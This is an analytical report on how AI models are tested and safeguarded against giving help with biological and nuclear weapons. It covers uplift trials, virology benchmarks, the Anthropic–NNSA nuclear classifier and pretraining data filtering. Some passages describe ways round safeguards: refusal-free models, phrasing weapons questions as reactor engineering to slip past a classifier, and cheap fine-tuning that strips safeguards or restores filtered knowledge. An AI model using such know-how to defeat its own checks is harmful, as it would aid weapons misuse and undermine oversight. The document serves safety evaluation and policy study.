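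Only the biologists in the GPT-4 group could use a version that did not refuse requests. They worked at a secure site, where staff watched their screens and took away their phones. The students had the standard GPT-4 and lost time trying to get around its safeguards. All 100 participants were US citizens or permanent residents, passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement.

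Each question in the experiment dealt with a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon. OpenAI also limited the number of participants. A larger study would have given a more reliable result but would have exposed more people to the knowledge the company was trying to contain.

On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It also raised their completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The biologists gained more, but only they had the version without refusals, so the study cannot separate the effect of their expertise from the effect of removing refusals.

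Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the dispute that followed over the statistics. When researchers make many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so OpenAI had required stronger evidence for each one. With ten comparisons, for example, the usual 5% threshold drops to 0.5%. Critics objected that this correction had turned a positive finding into a null one. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the improvement would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also noted that ordinary statistical practice guards against false alarms, but that missing a real danger may be the worse mistake in a safety test. The critics had a fair point, since by OpenAI's own reasoning it arguably should have been readier to count the improvement as real.

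Walsh also noticed a problem with the scoring. Someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones, and so could score the same as someone who knew almost nothing. He asked who should pay for such research, too. A company that studies its own model has an interest in the result, but an independent group may be unable to get an unreleased or modified version like the one OpenAI gave its biologists.

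### Why these results expired

Neither study could prove that chatbots gave no help. OpenAI put 25 people in each of its four groups, enough to detect only very large effects, and RAND's groups were smaller. RAND also did not measure how far the models fell short of being useful, so its result did not indicate how soon a better model might become useful.

Early in 2025, Anthropic ran a small controlled study with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found some uplift for novices, although even the best plan written with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A few months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, partly because its trials of that model had found notable uplift (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected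 some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" risk level in its safety framework (Fortune, 2025).

A null result is therefore evidence about the models and users tested, and only weak evidence about later models with new capabilities. People who have worked with chatbots for years may also get more from the same model than the volunteers of 2023 did. Alarming results are limited too, because a plan that impresses a panel of experts may still fail in the laboratory.

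### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested in a laboratory whether language models help novices do biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The models ran without the filters that might have blocked some answers.

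The participants attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring genetic material. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which supplies to choose. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

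The main measure was success at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and a separate panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The tasks were much harder than either group had expected, and nine successes were too few to show much about the models' effect. A trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

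People with models did better on other measures. In the cell task, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62.

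The participants' records suggest why the effect was small. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners would have had trouble noticing these errors. The people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than the others. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more confident that a model would have helped.

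The laboratory was equipped for them, and participants worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. But the participants had only mid-2025 models, worked alone and had little practice in using them. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their estimate as a worst case. The trial is good evidence that those models did not give most beginners a virologist's skills in eight weeks. It cannot rule out a moderate benefit, and it did not test later models.

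### Novices at a computer

In the same month, Zhang and colleagues published a study with a very different result. They gave novices eight sets of demanding biology problems that could all be done at a computer. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, each typically did one long task under one of the two conditions. The participants used several models with their ordinary safeguards, and nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse.

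Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. That comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because they had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use a model. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online.

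Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. Zhang and colleagues took this to mean that people were not getting all the help the models could give. A novice might, for example, overrule a correct answer or ask a vague question.

The laboratory trial's range ends at 2.62, just below the start of the computer study's range at 2.63. The lack of overlap proves little by itself, because the two figures measure different things and the studies had different participants and tasks. But models evidently helped far more with written problems than with hands-on work. A safety assessment based only on written problems will probably overstate what a novice can do in a laboratory, at least with models of that generation.

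### The Virology Capabilities Test

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers and testers rely heavily on benchmarks. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its collaborators introduced in 2025, is among the most widely cited in this field. Its questions, some of which include images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories, where much of the relevant knowledge is not in textbooks.

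Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model has to pick out every true one. Random guessing has a 1 in 16 chance of getting a question with four statements right, and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. Virologists answered questions they had not seen before and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. SecureBio puts this expert baseline at 21.6%, which looks low for specialists because an answer with a single mistake counts as wrong.

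Models passed that level in 2025. Zhang and colleagues note that the best model then outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November 2026 model, scored about 61%, nearly three times the expert baseline. GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, scored roughly three percentage points lower, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio has also written a second version of the test, with answers that are harder to guess from clues in the wording. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that version too, so such clues probably do not explain its lead over the experts.

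SecureBio left refused questions out of these scores, so a member of the public using a model with its full safeguards will get less help than the scores suggest. Virologists also wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their laboratory trial partly because those models scored highly on this test, but they gave beginners only modest help. The rise in scores since then is a good reason to repeat the trial, but not enough to predict its result.

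### Testing neighbouring knowledge

In March 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and the data company Scale AI worked with a large group of academics and consultants to release the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Outsiders can check these questions and try them on other models, which they cannot do with OpenAI's unpublished questions on tacit knowledge.

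They could publish the test because its questions are only a "proxy" for dangerous knowledge, as the name indicates. The questions cover related material, such as the background a person would need first, or a harmless component of a harmful process. Similarly, an exam on how combination locks work would not teach anyone to open a particular safe, but a person who failed it probably could not open one. Specialists also checked the questions and removed those that revealed too much.

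Anyone can therefore run the benchmark on any model. Its creators also used it to study "unlearning", extra training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model while leaving the rest intact. If the model's score falls to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers, it has apparently lost the neighbouring knowledge and perhaps the dangerous knowledge too.

The method's weakness is that it assumes the two kinds of knowledge go together. A model can score well because it knows ordinary microbiology, so a capable tutor could look dangerous. A low score is more reassuring, though a model might still know a dangerous fact without the background that usually comes with it. Once published, the questions and answers can also end up in the training data of later models and raise their scores without making them more dangerous.

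### Do models add anything to public information?

At the end of 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made the fullest statement of the sceptics' case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the available studies and concluded that these did not support the popular fears. Every study that had compared a language model with the internet had found either no statistically significant uplift or, in the case of Anthropic's Claude 3, a "minor" uplift reported without enough detail to judge. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in all of those studies. Some of the team worked for Cohere and Mistral AI, which sell language models and would gain from lighter rules, but their description of the evidence at the time was accurate.

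They had support from the people who ran the tests. OpenAI said after its study that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice were "already just a quick internet search away", and that there was more dangerous material online than it had realised. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's testimony that some of the necessary knowledge is not on Google. Both claims could be true of different steps, but neither company could publish the examples that would settle the question.

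Peppin and colleagues put more weight on what happens after someone has the information. An attacker must also acquire materials and equipment, produce the agent, test it and release it. By some estimates, only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. OpenAI agreed that bioterrorism is rare even though the information is easy to find, and inferred that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck. Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to study every step from finding the information to releasing the agent, and wanted more attention paid to AI tools built specifically for biology. Biden's order had already set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

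Suppose, using invented numbers, that a would-be attacker has a 20% chance of getting the information right, and that everything else then succeeds once in a thousand attempts. The whole plan works once in 5,000 attempts. If a model raises the 20% chance to 40%, the plan works once in 2,500. A sceptic can fairly say that the chance is still tiny, and someone who fears a pandemic can fairly say that the danger has doubled and that a product with hundreds of millions of users may also increase the number of people who try. People do disagree in this way, and OpenAI admitted that nobody yet knew how much uplift should count as dangerous.

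The calculation also assumes that a model helps only with the first step. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey challenged that assumption in December 2025, in the RAND paper that warned of a false sense of security. They argued that much of what people call tacit knowledge can be put into words, and that a model can supply those words when someone needs them. They used past cases to identify what makes such technical projects succeed. They also questioned models from 2024 about a demanding virological task, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

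But Brent and McKelvey could recognise a good answer, and nobody tested in a laboratory whether a beginner could follow the guidance. The trial of 153 novices came closer to such a test, using newer models and a harmless virus, and almost all the novices failed to complete the central tasks. That counts against the claim that models can already guide any motivated user. But a determined attacker might persist for longer than the trial's eight weeks, and need not be a complete beginner at the start.

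The trial partly supports them on tacit knowledge itself. Growing human cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize when the cells look healthy, skills that scientists usually learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues had expected most novices to find it difficult, but more than half of those without a language model taught themselves to do it. Both groups chose YouTube as the most helpful resource.

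## Classified nuclear knowledge and AI companies, 2024 to 2026

An AI company can hire a virologist to check whether its model gives dangerous advice about viruses. Checking a model's advice about nuclear weapons is harder because much of what a grader would need to know is Restricted Data. This information is secret under US law even if a private citizen works it out, and most AI researchers have no clearance to see it. They can ask a model how to design a warhead, but they cannot lawfully find out whether the answer is right, and a government physicist who spots a mistake cannot tell them where it is.

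When OpenAI tested o1, a model it released in 2024, it used no classified information or Restricted Data, and it acknowledged that it therefore could not assess some steps in developing a nuclear or radiological weapon. Based on unclassified information, it concluded that o1 with its safeguards could not meaningfully help anyone develop such a weapon. It added that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

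### Claude in a top secret environment

Anthropic started working with the Department of Energy in April 2024 through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff could not type classified questions into the public version of Claude, so Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use. The NNSA then tested it in a top secret environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that Anthropic believed nobody had used a leading model in such a setting before.

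The testers began with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. They looked for ways the models could be misused, for example to develop weapons. Anthropic did not disclose the findings but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

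The NNSA has good reason not to publish the test results, because publishing a model's answer and calling it wrong would tell readers something about the right one. But the public still does not know whether either model gave any dangerous help, or how hard the testers tried to get it.

In October 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum directing the NNSA to lead the government's testing of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). The memorandum gave the department 120 days to try to develop a quick, systematic way to test models. The deadline fell in February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, and the work with Anthropic continued under the new administration.

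### From secret tests to a shared list

After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard. The agency drew up a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and wrote it at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read. The staff used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, which the company announced in August 2025.

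Anthropic and the NNSA then had to check that the classifier worked. Anthropic called this the most challenging part, because the NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. They agreed to test the classifier on invented conversations. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

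Anthropic therefore never saw the secrets behind the indicators, so its staff could not have noticed if the NNSA had left an important indicator off the list. The agency also could not tell whether real users would phrase their questions like the invented ones, because it never saw the customer conversations that the classifier would have to judge.

### What the test results can support

Anthropic reported that the classifier labeled 96.2% of prompts correctly, detecting 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagging none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described the other 5.2% of harmful prompts as harmless conversations that the tool had flagged, then corrected the story to say that they were harmful ones it had missed.

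These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the overall error rate (3.8%) equals the miss rate for harmful prompts (5.2%) multiplied by the share of prompts that were harmful, and 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73. By contrast, Anthropic describes nuclear conversations of any kind as rare among its users.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 219 were harmful and 81 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. It raised no false alarms on the 81 harmless prompts, which is a good result but doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. A classifier that wrongly flags a share *r* of harmless conversations has a (1 − *r*)^81 chance of making no mistakes on 81 of them, and that chance falls to 5%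 when *r* is about 3.6%. By the usual statistical standard, the test is therefore compatible with any false alarm rate from zero to about 3.6%.

The difference matters a lot when real cases are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people discuss nuclear subjects with Claude and 100 of them want help with a weapon. The classifier would flag about 95 of the 100 at the detection rate in the test, and the number of innocent people it flagged would depend on the false alarm rate.

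| False alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 95 | about 36,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

In the first case, a reviewer would read about 380 conversations to find one that mattered, and in the last case about two. The published test cannot distinguish between these cases. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because a program that called every conversation harmless would be right 99.99% of the time.

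Missed conversations may be less of a problem than they seem, because a person planning a weapon would ask many questions. If the classifier missed each question independently 5.2% of the time, someone who asked three would escape notice about once in 7,000 attempts. The actual rate is probably higher, because a person who has learned to make one question look like reactor engineering can do the same with the next.

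### False alarms in real use

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier soon mistook some harmless discussions of the news for attempts at misuse. A second tool corrected these mistakes by summarising groups of flagged conversations so that they could be judged together, which showed that they were about current events.

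The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who were testing the company's systems and did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the original test, because the red teamers had not written their prompts to suit the classifier. But they were deliberately asking alarming questions, which a careful spy would avoid. Anthropic said the classifier performed well on real traffic but gave no figures for how many conversations it had flagged or how many of those were harmless.

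### Can anyone test for secrets the model never learned?

Critics quoted in WIRED in 2025 questioned how much the tests showed. Testers who find no nuclear secrets in Claude may have learned only that Anthropic never trained it on any, and a classifier based on such tests could give false reassurance about a model that did contain some.

This is a fair criticism of any claim that a clean result proves the testers' questions were thorough. But a model might also work out sensitive information from public sources. The three Livermore physicists tried to design a whole bomb that way in the 1960s, and in the *Progressive* case the government argued that public facts could become secret when somebody combined them. To know whether a model has worked out sensitive information, someone has to compare its reasoning with the classified answer, and very few people outside the government's weapons programme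 can do so. The comparison also has to be repeated for each new model, because the NNSA's findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet are weak evidence about a successor that is much better at physics.

Officials and Anthropic have defended the work on similar grounds. Wendin Smith, who ran the NNSA's counterterrorism and counterproliferation work, told Axios in 2024 that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for this kind of evaluation. Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, said the industry led in developing models but the government had knowledge needed to evaluate some of the risks. Anthropic also presents the classifier as preparation for more capable models. These arguments do not fully answer the critics, because the evidence that would show whether the testing was any good is secret.

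The critics also asked whether private companies should hold sensitive nuclear information at all. The arrangement with the NNSA partly avoids this problem, because Anthropic can run the classifier without any classified information. But the list of indicators is sensitive, because a reader could learn from it which topics weapons specialists find most worrying. That makes it an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so that others could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Any company that receives such a list to protect its customers could also leak it.

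The Department of Energy is also bringing the same companies' models into its laboratories for ordinary research. Anthropic has joined the department's Genesis Mission, which aims to combine frontier AI with government supercomputers and decades of experimental data. Some of the department's 17 national laboratories design nuclear weapons, so officials will have to decide which of those laboratories' records to share with commercial models.

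### The government breaks with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for mass surveillance of Americans or to fire weapons without human involvement. The dispute was not about testing Claude for nuclear risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation Anthropic challenged in court.

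*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Agencies had been ordered to phase out the technology within six months. Nearly three weeks after the order, the department gave the same answer to The Hill, which reported in *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026) that the effect on nuclear weapons research was unclear.

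The episode showed how easily the arrangement could end, since Anthropic had volunteered for it and no law required either side to continue. A company can keep running a classifier it has already built, but only the NNSA can check a new model against classified knowledge or revise the indicators as models improve.

In June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that set up classified tests of AI models, but only of their ability to attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not mention nuclear weapons, but it describes some of the protections that a nuclear version would need, including confidentiality rules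 and precautions against insiders misusing their access.

The companies' public reports do not supply the missing information. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 that month, its summary of the dangers it had assessed covered chemical and biological weapons and the risks of AI acting on its own, but not nuclear weapons.

Other companies have closer ties to the government than they had in 2024, though not always for testing. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release. Shortly after the break with Anthropic, Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Defense Department's classified network. Soldiers and analysts would use the models there, which is different from having weapons scientists question them, but a company that already runs a model on a classified network has solved one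 of the practical problems of such testing.

### Proposals for cleared teams

Two weeks before Trump's order, Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson (2026) proposed closer cooperation between AI companies and governments in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*. Hersman had directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. She and Nelson argued that AI companies lack the classified intelligence to understand what states and terrorist groups are trying to do, while governments lack data on suspicious users and don't fully understand what the models can do. They wanted partnerships in which people with clearances on both sides could examine both kinds of information together.

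They also thought that companies had focused too much on the threat of a lone terrorist with a virus and neglected chemical weapons, explosives and state weapons programmes. They suspected that some companies had retreated from their safety commitments partly because they lacked the classified data to fulfil them. They offered no direct evidence for this, and commercial pressure would explain a retreat just as well.

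The main weakness of the classifier project was that only the NNSA knew the secret reasons for the indicators and only Anthropic could see the real conversations they flagged. A cleared team could fix this, because the same person could see both and notice if an indicator was catching students but missing engineers.

The same person would know both the secrets and the weak points of the filter, which would make her a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. She could not explain a classified reason to colleagues without clearances, so they might have to change the filter on her word alone. The *Progressive*'s lawyers had a similar difficulty with their clients in 1979. Many AI researchers are also foreign citizens, who would struggle to get an American clearance. Users who accept that a company scans their messages for dangerous content may object if government officials read them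 too.

Hersman and Nelson wrote that such partnerships would take more innovation than anything governments and companies had attempted before. They did not specify who would employ the team, what it could tell the company, or whether the team could delay a model's release.

### The 2026 Asilomar meeting

In April 2026 more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and the American national laboratories met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies organised the meeting to get AI developers and weapons specialists talking before a crisis forced them to.

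*Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), an event programme from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists speakers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the weapons laboratories at Livermore and Sandia. Hersman sat on the opening panel. One session covered how to improve red teaming for nuclear and biological misuse, and whether the industry could regulate itself.

In June the organisers published seven principles, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Under the principles, developers should assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as the risks grow, and limits on access to dangerous capabilities should accompany efforts to reduce states' reasons for seeking weapons. Other principles concern human control of nuclear weapons and the use of AI to monitor treaties.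 The conference secretariat adopted the text after the discussions, so the text doesn't commit the companies or governments that took part. It also doesn't settle who should receive a clearance or how developers should test for knowledge they may not possess.

The organisers' more practical proposal is a permanent forum where AI companies and weapons experts would decide together which capabilities to examine more closely or restrict. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that companies may be the first to notice a new capability but need weapons experts to judge whether it is dangerous.

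Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, also questioned the threat that much of the testing is designed around. They called it the "bomb in a cave", in which terrorists or a weak state use AI to overcome the obstacles to building a nuclear weapon. They accepted that the fear was legitimate, especially for synthetic biology, but pointed out that a bomb still requires fissile material, precision manufacturing and a way to deliver it. They thought AI was more likely to help a technically advanced country past particular bottlenecks, or to help an existing nuclear power design better warheads.

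If they are right, a classifier on a commercial chatbot covers only a small part of the nuclear danger. A state's engineers would ask narrow questions that resemble ordinary industrial work, and they could use a model running on their own computers, where no American company could see the questions. The classifier would be most useful against amateurs, who are the least likely to obtain plutonium. It might still help officials notice a clumsy attempt early, and its expense is small compared with the damage a mistake would do.

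Shaw and colleagues reported that several leading AI companies and some governments had agreed that the process needed to continue. They also wanted to include companies that do not yet regard nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility, and people from outside the powerful Western states. Wider membership would make a forum more legitimate but would make classified matters harder to discuss. The second meeting, planned for April 2027 with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, will have to work mainly with information that every participant may lawfully hear.

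## Disputes over what weapons knowledge companies and models should hold, 2025 to 2026

In March 2026 the BBC reported that Anthropic was looking for a specialist in chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. According to the story, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished, applicants needed at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, as well as knowledge of dirty bombs, which use an ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material. OpenAI was advertising for a researcher in biological and chemical risks at up to $455,000 a year, almost double Anthropic's offer.

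Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher who co-presents the BBC's *AI Decoded*, asked whether it is ever safe to let AI systems handle weapons-relevant information. She said that no international treaty or other regulation covers this kind of work, and that all of it was "happening out of sight". The BBC also reported that some experts warned that the approach gives AI tools information about weapons, even if the companies instruct the tools not to use it.

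Hare's point about regulation is slightly too broad. US law restricts nuclear weapon design information no matter who holds it, and export controls can apply to other technical knowledge. But neither sets rules for how an AI company stores a document a chemist has written for it, or requires the company to disclose that it has the document.

Anthropic told the BBC that the job resembled others it had already created in sensitive areas. By July, according to Axios' *Help wanted*, it was advertising 32 jobs for people who would prevent dangerous uses of AI, most of them paying in the middle or upper $200,000s. One was for an analyst of radiological and nuclear harms, but others dealt with financial scams and cybercrime, so not all the hires would bring weapons knowledge. A spokesperson said Anthropic regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its systems before release, and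 that the adverts name the exact harm because the company could not otherwise recruit the right people.

Few people have the right background. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, wrote that the explosives job seemed to be attracting relatively few candidates on LinkedIn, and a copy of the advert is dated six weeks after the BBC's report. Axios wrote that talent was moving to private companies instead of government. If so, some of the people who could check a company's claims about chemical weapons may end up working for that company.

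### Where a specialist's knowledge goes

The companies' answer explains why they want specialists, but not what happens to the information the specialists bring. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) summarised the BBC's story by saying that the new employee would help "train" Claude, which suggests that a chemist would teach the model about bombs. The advert, Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), describes the work as shaping how AI systems handle sensitive information, much of which an employee can do without teaching the model anything new.

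If the specialist writes test questions, the model learns nothing from answering them, because its weights don't change. The danger is that a thief could steal the file of questions and answers, or an engineer could accidentally include it in the training data for a later model. Even without the answers, the questions would be an attention hazard.

Grading a model's answer creates a more sensitive document than the answer alone. If a model writes a page of instructions with one ruinous mistake, the page becomes far more useful once an expert marks the mistake. A company can limit this risk by keeping only the score and destroying the marked pages. If the company used the grades to reward the model for correct answers, the expert's knowledge would enter the model, but a company that only wants to measure the danger has no reason to do that.

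A specialist may also help build a filter, a program that learns from examples to recognise dangerous text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which the researchers had no labelled documents for comparing their filters. They had a version of Claude without refusals answer questions from the public WMDP benchmark, and used its answers as samples of harmful text. They also listed names that warrant extra caution. For one filter, they trained a "canary model" on harmful documents so that it would recognise similar ones.

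The BBC's experts were therefore literally right about at least one AI tool, though it was an internal detector, not a product. A company that builds such a detector has to guard it as closely as the documents it was trained on. An ordinary filter reveals less because it returns only a verdict, although someone who can query it many times may discover what it misses. Specialists may not have to reveal everything they know. For the nuclear classifier, government scientists gave Anthropic a list of warning signs but withheld the secrets behind it.

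Weapons information can reach customers directly only if the company trains its public model on it. Training a model to refuse doesn't require this, since the examples can pair a dangerous question with a refusal instead of an answer. Nothing in the adverts or the companies' statements suggests that they planned to train their products on weapons chemistry. Outsiders can't check this, however, and Hare's complaint about secrecy has some force here. The hiring also brings test questions, marked answers and knowledgeable people together in one company, which makes it more attractive to spies whether or not its chatbot was trained on weapons information.

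### Filtering what language models learn

Some researchers have tried the opposite policy of keeping weapons information out of the model. Before training, a program removes documents on the chosen subject from the collected text, and the developer trains the model from scratch on the rest. Removing knowledge afterwards is harder, because training meant to remove it usually suppresses it without erasing it, and a little more training can bring it back.

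This policy still requires people who understand weapons to specify what the program should remove. The program must also be cheap enough to run on hundreds of millions of documents. Chen and colleagues found that their most accurate filter, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have cost too much to run on all the text, so they used a much smaller model. They then trained pairs of models, one on all the text and one on the filtered text, and tested both on the WMDP questions.

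Filtering reduced the model's score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed only about a third of the model's margin over guessing. The model did no worse on general knowledge, prose or code. Because the effect was partial and the unfiltered model scored little better than guessing, the experiment is weak evidence of how well filtering would work on a model that can outscore virologists.

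It also exposed a problem with testing filters on invented documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been the best at sorting these, but when the researchers added it as a second check on real documents, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspected that real training documents differ too much from invented ones. Anthropic and the government had also tested the nuclear classifier on invented conversations.

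A larger study appeared the same month from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each and filtered only biology. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A language model read 24,453 scientific papers on sensitive biology and extracted a list of key terms. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms passed without further checks, as about 92% of them did.
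2. A small classifier, which had learned from examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word list caught, about 8% of all documents. Much of that text was probably ordinary biology. In the last phase of training, the classifier kept nearly half of the documents that the word list alone would have removed.

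Multiple-choice tests can hide what a model knows. On WMDP's biology questions, someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that models could answer without seeing the question, and ran another test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that test, models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, and the filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

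The researchers then attacked their own models by training them further on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, or fragments of words. Safeguards that developers add after training failed more than ten times sooner, and some failed even when the extra training was unrelated to biology. A business that adapts a model to its own documents could remove such a safeguard by accident.

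Filtering did not help when the model was given the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. A chatbot that can search the web could find such summaries itself. The researchers replied that anyone with such a search tool could read the papers directly, so the model would add little. That argument is convincing for experts, but a beginner might not understand the papers and would then benefit from a model that can explain them.

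A different safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of dangerous subjects, stopped it from using the summaries. No combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied summary at once. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but found no clear improvement over filtering alone. In the University of Oxford's press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025), Stephen Casper, one of the team, said a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper supports this claim only for the amount of further training the team tried.

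Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack costs about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that an attacker who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run thousands. They thought the real obstacle would be finding good text to train on, since WMDP's documents and questions had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

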